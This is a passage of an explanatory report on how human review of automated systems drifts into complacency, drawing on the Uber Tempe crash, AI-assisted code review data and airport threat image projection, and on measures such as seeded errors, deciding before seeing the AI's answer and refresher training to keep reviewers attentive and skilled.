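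The written plan was meant to prevent this. It called for fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, and for helicopters to switch to the zone's own radio frequency and identification code. But three years into the operation, helicopter crews routinely entered before the fighters and kept using the outside frequency and code. The controllers in a radar aircraft had got used to this. These departures from the plan rarely mattered, because helicopters and fighters seldom had to deal with each other.

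That morning, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the plan, so they did not expect friendly helicopters in the zone. They got no friendly reply to their electronic query, flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and fired. Each group's habits had worked well enough for its own daily tasks, but they became deadly when another group relied on the written procedure.

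### Rasmussen and the pull of cost and effort

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Rasmussen asked why work tends to move towards danger. He pictured work as moving inside three boundaries, beyond which it costs too much for the business to survive, demands more effort than people can bear, or stops being safe. Managers push away from high costs and staff push away from excessive effort, so together they push the work towards the safety boundary.

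Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but they may discover where the safety boundary is only by crossing it. Having several safeguards makes the boundary even harder to see, because dropping one usually has no visible effect while the others hold. Each department can therefore relax its own safeguard without knowing that the others have done the same.

| Account | What changes | What an auditor might find |
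|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | The standard people apply | A series of signed waivers |
| Snook | What people do, while the written rule stays | A rule that nobody follows |
| Rasmussen | The time and money available for each case | Rising quotas and shrinking budgets |

All of these can happen in one hospital. The pharmacist's manager first waived the second check of high-risk drugs on a busy day. If he justified each later waiver by saying the previous one had done no harm, he was normalizing deviance. If the finance department cuts the monthly audit from 400 prescriptions to 100 to save money, it is responding to the cost pressure Rasmussen described. The procedure requires the pharmacist to complete a checklist before she releases each drug, so if she fills in the whole day's checklist at five o'clock, her practice has drifted.

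The late checklist may do no harm until somebody relies on it. Suppose the hospital's software committee reads that a second pharmacist confirms every high-risk drug, and switches off some alerts that seem redundant. But the pharmacists have stopped doing the second check because they trust the alerts. Both decisions look sensible, yet together they leave some dangerous prescriptions with no effective check.

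### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board had video of the operator. According to the board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

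The automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. They named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The video proves that the operator monitored far too little, but not that the car's reliability was the reason. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody reported reviewing how attentive she was on earlier trips.

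The operator's attention mattered so much because Uber had weakened other safeguards. It had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations later suggested that this braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Uber's own system held back hard braking for a second after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash by then, the system did not use it to reduce the impact.

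Uber had also removed the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, the company installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB pointed out that the second operator had been another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her duties. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

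Supervision was also weak. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so this number doesn't show how common phone use was. The supervisors could have made 20 checks or 2,000.

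Rasmussen's account best fits the removal of the second operator, because Uber made this change openly and for efficiency. The neglected videos look more like practical drift, since Uber said that managers made random spot-checks. But the NTSB did not establish that supervisors had ever watched more of them, so this review may have been nominal from the start. There is only slight evidence of normalization of deviance. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, yet it dismissed only nine of the 18 offenders and retrained the others, though their violations may have differed in seriousness.

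### What a clean record can prove

Organisations often relax a routine because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Statistics can show how much safety such a record proves. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

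After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 30 weeks of the pharmacist's work.

Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. All 24 earlier flights had returned, but that record alone could not rule out a risk of about 12 per cent per flight of losing the shuttle. A clean record is also evidence only about similar conditions, and it was much colder that morning than at any earlier launch.

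Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. Even with no deaths, this record would have been compatible with a rate as high as one every 187,000 miles. American drivers average a little over one per 100 million miles, so the cars could have been hundreds of times more dangerous. Some of the trips had two people in the car, so they were weak evidence of how safe the cars were with one.

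All of this assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share q of errors and the rest never come to light, the bound rises to

p ≈ 3/(q × n)

| Cases with no error found | Bound if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch half | If they catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

A record of no errors found limits only the rate at which reviewers catch errors, which is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. It cannot show whether the software makes few errors or the reviewers miss most of them. Suppose two hospitals use the same software, which makes an error in 0.5 per cent of cases. Reviewers at the first catch 90 per cent of the errors, and reviewers at the second catch 10 per cent. The chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 26 per cent at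 the first hospital and 86 per cent at the second. Weak review therefore makes a clean record more likely, and that record then seems to show that closer review is unnecessary.

Cutting the sample has the same effect. If the true error rate is 1 per cent and auditors catch every error they examine, a quarterly sample of 400 cases has only a 2 per cent chance of coming out clean. Suppose this happens once and the hospital halves the sample as a reward. The chance of a clean result rises to 13 per cent, and further halving raises it to 37 and then 61 per cent, even though the software has not improved.

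### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Review can also become less thorough because there is more to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

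Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46, which accounts for only part of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

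The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, and the nature of review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
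| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold, while the number with a written comment grew by about two-thirds. Reviewers did not do less work overall. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

This looks more like Rasmussen's pressure than growing trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to decision. Towards the end, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the shift was official policy.

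The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, because users can expose a fault that reviewers missed. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and the effort of maintaining poor code. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

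Public software projects show a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already low, at about 50 per cent, in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

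Using AI for some of the review does not seem to solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no sign that those who used AI for review were free of this problem. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

### Drift or sensible adaptation?

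Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In *System Effects*, a later article, Vaughan points out that many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission. Neither the O-ring damage nor the falling foam that later led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia stood out as a danger signal at the time. An investigator who knows which part failed can find a history of ignored warnings about it, but she could have found similar histories for parts that never failed.

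Like the accidents Strauch reviewed, the famous cases attracted attention because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often relaxed routines lead to harm. The study by He et al. avoids this bias because the researchers chose the company for its target and its data, not for a bad outcome, and the study reports no disaster.

Some departures from procedure are improvements. Written rules cannot foresee every situation, and railway unions have long been able to slow trains down just by following every rule. If a hospital's software now makes it impossible to order a tenfold overdose of a drug, a second pharmacist who checks only for that error is wasting her time. Treating every departure as drift would preserve many useless checks that take time away from useful ones.

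To tell a justified change in a review routine from drift, a manager can begin with the reason for the change. "The software now blocks this dose" would be a good reason even on the first day. "Nothing has happened" is weaker, because the record could look clean only because weak review missed the errors. The reason must also cover everything the old routine did. Uber's tablet made it easier to record events, but it did not replace the second person watching the road.

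The manager should then compare the new routine with the original one. Each increase, such as from 110 prescriptions a day to 120, may seem harmless, but the hospital should judge the whole increase to 200. She should also ask who else relies on the old routine and whether they know about the change. The helicopter crews' habits might have been safe if the fighter pilots had known about them.

A sound adaptation should also pass a test that could show it to be worse than the old routine. The hospital could decide what result would make it restore the old routine, then run both for a month and compare how many seeded errors each one catches. The software company could have experienced engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed. If the engineers would catch every serious fault, finding none in 300 changes would show that fewer than about 1 per cent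 of the unreviewed changes contain one. The company would need a sample of 600 to show the same if the engineers would catch only half of the serious faults.

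## Measures to keep reviewers attentive

A hospital that plants errors to compare two routines could keep planting them afterward, so that its reviewers see errors often enough to keep looking for them. Many airports already do this with the staff who search X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. These screeners aren't checking a machine's decisions, but like the pharmacist, they almost never encounter what they are looking for.

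### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Threat image projection is software that inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the usual rate is 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was a inserted image. If it was, she examines the X-ray again with the image removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.

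Airports use these seeds to counter the low-prevalence effect and to give screeners feedback. Buser gave 71 professional screeners two one-hour tests. Threats appeared in an eighth of the images in one test and half in the other. As in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, hits and false alarms both rose when threats were common. The screeners knew beforehand how common threats would be, yet they took about 20 minutes of screening to adjust their criterion fully. This suggests that telling reviewers how often errors occur has less effect than letting them encounter errors. But threats were far more common in both tests than they are at airports, even with seeding, so the experiment can't show how much seeding at 1 to 4 per cent helps.

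Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million seeds shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. In 1,184 covert tests at the airport, auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past screeners, who found the item 79 per cent of the time. Screeners who did better on seeds also did better in the covert tests. The study estimated that a screener whose seed score was one standard deviation above average would find about 85 per cent of the items.

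Seed scores therefore reflect a real ability, but the study doesn't show that seeding improves it, because it had no comparison group that worked without seeds. An airport could test this by switching the seeds off in some lanes and comparing covert test results. However, even 1,184 tests, split evenly between lanes with and without seeds, would reliably detect only a difference of about seven percentage points or more. Four years of testing could miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

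### One seed a day in the pharmacy

The case for using seeded errors to measure a reviewer's performance is much stronger. In 100 working days, the pharmacist checks 20,000 prescriptions. If the software errs once in 10,000, she encounters about two real errors, far too few to judge her by.

One seeded error a day gives 100 errors in the same period. If she catches a share q of n seeds, the standard error of the estimate is

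SE = √[q(1 − q)/n]

With 80 caught out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Her true detection rate for errors of this kind is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. If she caught only 60 in the next 100 days, the hospital could be fairly sure that she had got worse, but a fall to 75 could easily be due to chance.

Comparing one pharmacist with another needs more caution. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed roughly 100 seeds before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people instead of luck. They recommend at least 80 per cent if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 per cent took between 159 and 324 seeds, depending on the half-year. A hospital could use 100 seeds to decide whom to offer help, but should not discipline anyone on that basis.

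At 2.4 minutes each, 100 seeds take four hours of the pharmacist's time. The larger burdens for the hospital are inventing plausible errors and making sure that a seed she misses never reaches a patient. Airports don't have the second problem, because the planted weapon exists only on the screen.

### Trust in the system, and seeds that look like seeds

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The pharmacist might likewise start to reject the software's good advice if nobody told her which errors were planted, because she would see an error in about one of every 200 prescriptions, some 50 times the software's true rate.

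A seed tests the reviewer, not the system. The hospital can tell her so in advance and label each seed as soon as she has made her decision, as airports do. She then knows that the software made only two of the errors she saw. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as seeds may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the screen shows that nothing was planted in it. They therefore want airports to keep running covert tests as well.

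People may also learn to recognise the seeds. Detection of seeds rose during the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. A screener who worked all four years would have seen about 2,800 seeds, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate nears 90 per cent.

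Some seeds look artificial, which can make them easier to spot. A planted bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or sit at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop and belt lie flat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six seeds looked artificial. They showed 600 seeded images from an airport to 83 screeners, mixed with images that contained no threat. Odd angles made threats easier to find, while impossible positions made no measurable difference. They estimate that screeners at the airport, who missed 11.7 per cent of seeds, would have missed 12.8 per cent if none had been at an odd angle.

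This distortion is small, and airports can reduce it further by inserting fewer weapon images among loose items in trays, where 45 per cent of the images looked artificial, compared with 7 per cent in bags. But the experiment did not test whether screeners gradually start to look for artificial images instead of weapons. A pharmacist could likewise start to look for seeded errors instead of real ones if every seeded error were a tenfold overdose for an invented patient.

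### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Complacency seems to grow when an automated task runs in the same way for a long time, so an employer can interrupt the automation by making the person do the task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated engine display for three 30-minute sessions. After 40 minutes, one group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes and then handed it back. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly took it over. For the remaining participants, the task stayed automated throughout.

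All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a manual period detected significantly more failures after it than before, although the automation was running again. The benefit could have come from renewed familiarity with the engine display or from the change of routine.

The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts until the next day. If the benefit fades within an hour or two, the person would have to take over several times a shift. In the experiment, the manual period took ten of the 90 minutes, so participants did a ninth of the automated work by hand. Where the automation performs better than the person, manual work also adds risk, though the practice may help preserve her skill.

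Handing the task back only to the people who need it saves labour, but the employer first has to identify them. The simulated automation failed often enough to show who they were within 40 minutes. Good workplace software fails too rarely for that, so an employer would need to plant errors to find out who should take the task back.

The pharmacist could do something similar by checking a few prescriptions each morning before she sees the software's result. The analogy may not hold, because she keeps making decisions, unlike a person watching an engine display.

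### Breaks, rotation and fewer cases

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. The limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, according to an airport security expert whom Buser consulted.

Buser's hour-long tests provide little support for frequent breaks. Some of the 71 screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, while the others worked for the full hour. The breaks made no measurable difference to detection, and no screener became worse at telling targets from non-targets. But screeners without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their work in the long run.

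She then ran a four-month field study in which 22 screeners inspected real bags in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They could work for up to an hour, but on average they stopped after about 35 minutes. Their detection of seeds declined during a session only when they were examining many images a minute. The coefficient printed for this result has the opposite sign, which may be a misprint. Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found a similar pattern at another airport. Detection there fell by two percentage points within sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute.

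The field study may make long sessions look safer than they are. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data from later minutes came mostly from people who still felt fresh. Results could be worse if everyone had to continue for an hour. Letting people choose when to stop may be a useful measure, and it costs less than relieving everyone after 20 minutes.

Both airport studies suggest that an employer should consider the pace of work as well as the length of a session. Slowing the work is expensive. If the hospital cut each pharmacist's daily quota from 200 prescriptions back to the original 120, it would need two-thirds more pharmacists for the same number of patients. It could save some of that money by lowering the quota only for high-risk drugs.

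Breaks and rotation affect the current shift, and neither of Buser's studies tested whether they help beyond it. A lower quota gives reviewers more time for each case every day, so it can have a lasting effect if they use that time.

### Warnings, accountability and a second person

The simplest measure is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told this half that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it still missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave a recommendation that contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average.

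Excessive trust does not fully explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they believed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They also made more correct responses overall than the students without an aid. The warning had given them a suitably low opinion of the aid, but they still didn't look at the instruments often enough. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar with coding agents. Their participants missed most silent errors even after hearing that the tests covered only basic functions.

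Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews, and prompted some of them to verify the aid's recommendations. Neither the prompts nor the second person reduced automation bias. Training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A second pharmacist adds little to a hospital's checks if she mostly trusts the software and the first pharmacist. If two pharmacists each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 96 per cent. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the total is 84 per cent for twice the labour. The second person is more useful if she decides without seeing the first one's answer, or if she has different information. Gaube and colleagues describe the latter arrangement, in which one person corrects single outputs as they appear while another looks for trends over days or weeks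 and might notice a fault that is invisible in any one case.

Holding people accountable worked better, at least with students. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked more and made fewer omission and commission errors. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

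The two results are compatible if accountability helps mainly where people have little of it. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own, so an experimenter who asks them to justify their decisions adds little. Students have nothing at stake until somebody asks them to do this. If so, accountability would most help reviewers whose approvals nobody examines. However, people who fear blame for a missed error may query harmless cases to protect themselves.

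### Changing what the reviewer sees

Designers can build some of these measures into the interface. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require showing reviewers the system's uncertainty and explaining its outputs, though their proposed framework doesn't test either measure.

Directing attention to doubtful cases can backfire if the reviewer relaxes on all the others. Suppose the pharmacist catches 80 per cent of errors when every prescription looks alike. The software then highlights the cases it is unsure about, and she catches 90 per cent of errors among those but only 40 per cent among the rest. If s is the share of errors that fall in highlighted cases, she now catches

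0.9s + 0.4(1 − s)

This exceeds 80 per cent only if s is above 0.8. If the highlighted cases contain half the errors, her overall rate falls to 65 per cent. The mammogram readers who missed unmarked cancers show that this danger is real. The hospital can check for it by placing some seeds among the cases without highlights. The change might still be worthwhile if it saved enough of her time.

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested this with 199 people who used a simulated AI's advice to choose ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. But the designs that worked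 best were also the ones participants liked least, so staff who can choose their own settings may switch the protection off.

Requiring a written reason for each approval is meant to keep reviewers attentive, but they can paste the same sentence every time. A reason that must name the evidence, such as the patient's latest kidney result, is harder to fake.

AI agents add another difficulty because the user may have to judge a plan before seeing any result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, with varying involvement in planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user took part in execution where necessary. But people easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. An approval screen that shows the plan is therefore a weak safeguard by itself,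 and a designer would do better to make the agent pause for approval again before each payment or other irreversible step.

### Measures tested for months and measures tested for an hour

Only the airport studies followed people for months. The other experiments lasted about 60 to 90 minutes, or a single session.

| Measure | Length of the test | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Four years | Unknown, for lack of a group without seeds |
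| Sessions of up to an hour, ended by choice | Four months | More misses late in a session, but only at a fast pace |
| Breaks every 20 minutes | One hour, on two occasions | None found |
| Ten minutes of manual control | 90 minutes | Fewer afterwards |
| Accountability | Single sessions | Fewer among students, no significant change among pilots |
| Prompts, or a second person | Single sessions | None found |
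| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Single session | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted |

A short test is enough to evaluate a break, which only has to work until the end of the shift. It tells us much less about a measure against complacency, because people may stop noticing a prompt or learn to click through a forced pause after seeing it many times. An employer who adopts such a measure can check whether it still works by continuing to seed errors and comparing the detection rate in the first 100 days with the rate a year later.

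## Measures to keep reviewers skilled

An attentive reviewer can still pass a dangerous case if she has lost the skill to recognise it. Breaks and warnings won't restore that skill, so she has to practise the work that the machine took over. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers find this suggestion "laughable", she wrote, they must provide practice on a simulator.

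### Hands-on control and simulators

Working by hand preserves only the skills it uses. Casner and colleagues found that the Boeing 747 pilots they tested still flew fairly well by hand, but nearly all made mistakes when navigating without the computer, a skill they no longer practised. Similarly, an operator who runs a stable plant by hand for half an hour keeps up her skill with the valves but probably gets no practice at diagnosing faults.

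Reviewers can practise on simulated faults. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Operators can learn to recognise a fault from simple pictures of the control panel if it produces a distinctive set of steady readings and they have time to wait for them. If they must notice how the readings change, they need a simulator that runs in real time. A prescription doesn't change while a pharmacist checks it, so a hospital could build a useful simulator for its pharmacists from old cases.

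Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and even when engineers foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations must therefore teach general strategies instead of specific responses. A trainer can simulate a rare event that the trainee doesn't know about, so that the trainee practises reasoning from the information available. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

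*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, supports her advice. People who had learnt how the parts of a system affect one another performed accurately after a long break and could handle new situations. Drill helped people retain a procedure but did not necessarily help them in new situations. A pharmacist who understands how failing kidneys slow the removal of a drug can therefore judge a new medicine better than one who has memorised a list of forbidden doses.

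### How well refreshers work

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three refreshers in three experiments with 240 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They had to complete at least 13 steps in the right order within three or four minutes. A week later, one group practised the start-up four times and could consult the manual. Another group took a skill test, in which they had one attempt and read that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third group rehearsed mentally, for instance by putting the steps in order on a computer without running the plant. The rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help.

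The table shows the mistakes they made, as a share of all possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, practice worked clearly better than the skill test, which did about as well as mental rehearsal. But the students who practised ran the plant four times and those who took the test ran it once, so repetition may explain the difference. Frank and Kluge suggest that a test might still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they describe all three as lasting about half an hour. A single start-up takes at most four minutes, so an employer could fit in several tests, but the experiments do not show how well that would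 work.

Mental rehearsal was less effective than the count of mistakes suggests. In the task with steps that depended on a reading, students who had rehearsed mentally produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160 litres for those who had taken the skill test. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), which reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, also found that mental rehearsal and a knowledge test preserved people's knowledge of a procedure but let their skill decline somewhat. A hospital that only quizzes its pharmacists on drug interactions could therefore get good scores from people who no longer spot an interaction in a real prescription.

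### How often to practise

In the 2022 review, skills taught over several sessions decayed little during a long period without use. This favours an hour of training every fortnight over three full days once a year, but it does not establish the best interval. Frank and Kluge's students were beginners who went only weeks without practice, so their results are a poor guide to how often an experienced reviewer needs a refresher.

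Diagnostic skills probably need more frequent practice than manual ones, since they seemed to fade faster in the studies of pilots. According to *Training principles to advance expertise*, people retain skills well but transfer them poorly to new tasks, and the reverse is true of factual knowledge. Manual practice should therefore closely resemble the real task, while diagnostic practice may need to cover many different cases.

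These are only tendencies. The 2022 review includes studies in which factual knowledge lasted well, and one in which the simplest and most familiar skill faded most despite practice. Nobody can derive a number of practice hours per month from these results. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone point out that refresher training is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. They tested five military controllers in a simulator as a first step towards fitting the training to each person's loss of skill.

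### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can also practise on their ordinary cases if the software hides its answer until they have recorded their own. The pharmacist then has to open the kidney results and judge the dose herself. The software's answer cannot influence her initial judgement, and her recorded answers show what she can do alone.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

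The radiologists who decided first were more independent of the AI, reporting 65 per cent of the findings it had flagged, compared with 71 per cent in the other group. Where the correct diagnosis was clearest, they were right somewhat more often when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and somewhat less often when it was right (94 against 96 per cent). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90 and 91 per cent.

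But they made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, although the AI alone was right 94 per cent of the time. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same drawback in other research, where experts who decided first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

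Deciding first took no measurable extra time, with the two groups averaging 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the trial could have missed a difference of more than a minute.

If people rarely revise their first answer, someone else could settle their disagreements with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The researchers recombined more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and of growths in the bowel. This arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

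The arrangement is a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice. People working alone often made the same mistake as the AI, and when the first person did, nobody looked at the case again. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. A hospital that employs pharmacists mainly to catch the software's rare errors might accept lower accuracy on other cases in order to catch more of those errors.

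Neither study measured whether deciding first preserves skill over time. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why it might matter. In the model, the AI is right in 80 per cent of cases, and letting it lead scores 0.80. Independent work scores 0.85 if people have worked independently before, but only 0.78 if the AI has led. An employer who compared the two only after years of AI-led work would conclude that the AI should keep leading, although those years were what had made independent work the worse option. The scores follow from the model's assumptions, so they show that this could happen but not how often it does.

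### Unaided days and archived cases

On an unaided day, the pharmacist does all her work without the software, so she practices the whole job, including deciding which results to open and how long to spend on each patient. To protect patients, the hospital can run the software in the background and hold back any prescription for which its assessment differs from hers. With this check, the unaided day has little downside for patients beyond some delay.

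Both deciding first and unaided days give reviewers unreliable feedback. The pharmacist learns only the software's answer, which may be wrong. If she and the software both pass a dangerous dose, nobody corrects her.

Archived cases with known answers solve this problem and give reviewers more practice with dangerous prescriptions in less time. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous before any check, a reviewer who checks 200 in a day without the automated system sees about two dangerous ones. A set of 40 archived cases, half of them dangerous, contains 20 and takes about two hours. The hospital can also give everyone comparable cases to measure changes in skill.

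But the archive contains only errors that somebody eventually found. Bainbridge described a similar limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults. The pharmacist also knows that she is doing an exercise, so a good score shows that she can recognise a dangerous dose when she is looking for one, but not that she looks for one during routine work. A hospital therefore has reason to combine archived cases with practice on live work.

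### Newcomers

A pharmacist who trained with the software may never have judged a dose alone. If the hospital makes her decide before seeing the software's answer, she will mostly be guessing. She needs to practice judging doses without the software and to be told when she is wrong.

An audit firm faces the same problem if software now matches invoices to payments, because graduates used to learn what normal accounts look like by doing that work. The firm could create a simulated client with a year of invoices, bank statements and a few planted frauds, and have its graduates match the records by hand before they supervise the software. They could meet more frauds in a week than in years of real audits, but they would get less practice dealing with clients who delay or give evasive answers.

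The firm should judge such a course by whether its graduates later catch more errors in real audits than similar auditors who did not take it. A high score on the simulated client would show only that they had learnt the simulation. Research on refreshers comes mostly from industrial and military training, so it cannot show whether such a course would produce good auditors, but it can help in designing the course. The beginners in Frank and Kluge's study forgot much of the start-up procedure within two weeks, which suggests that a single course at the start of a career is not enough.

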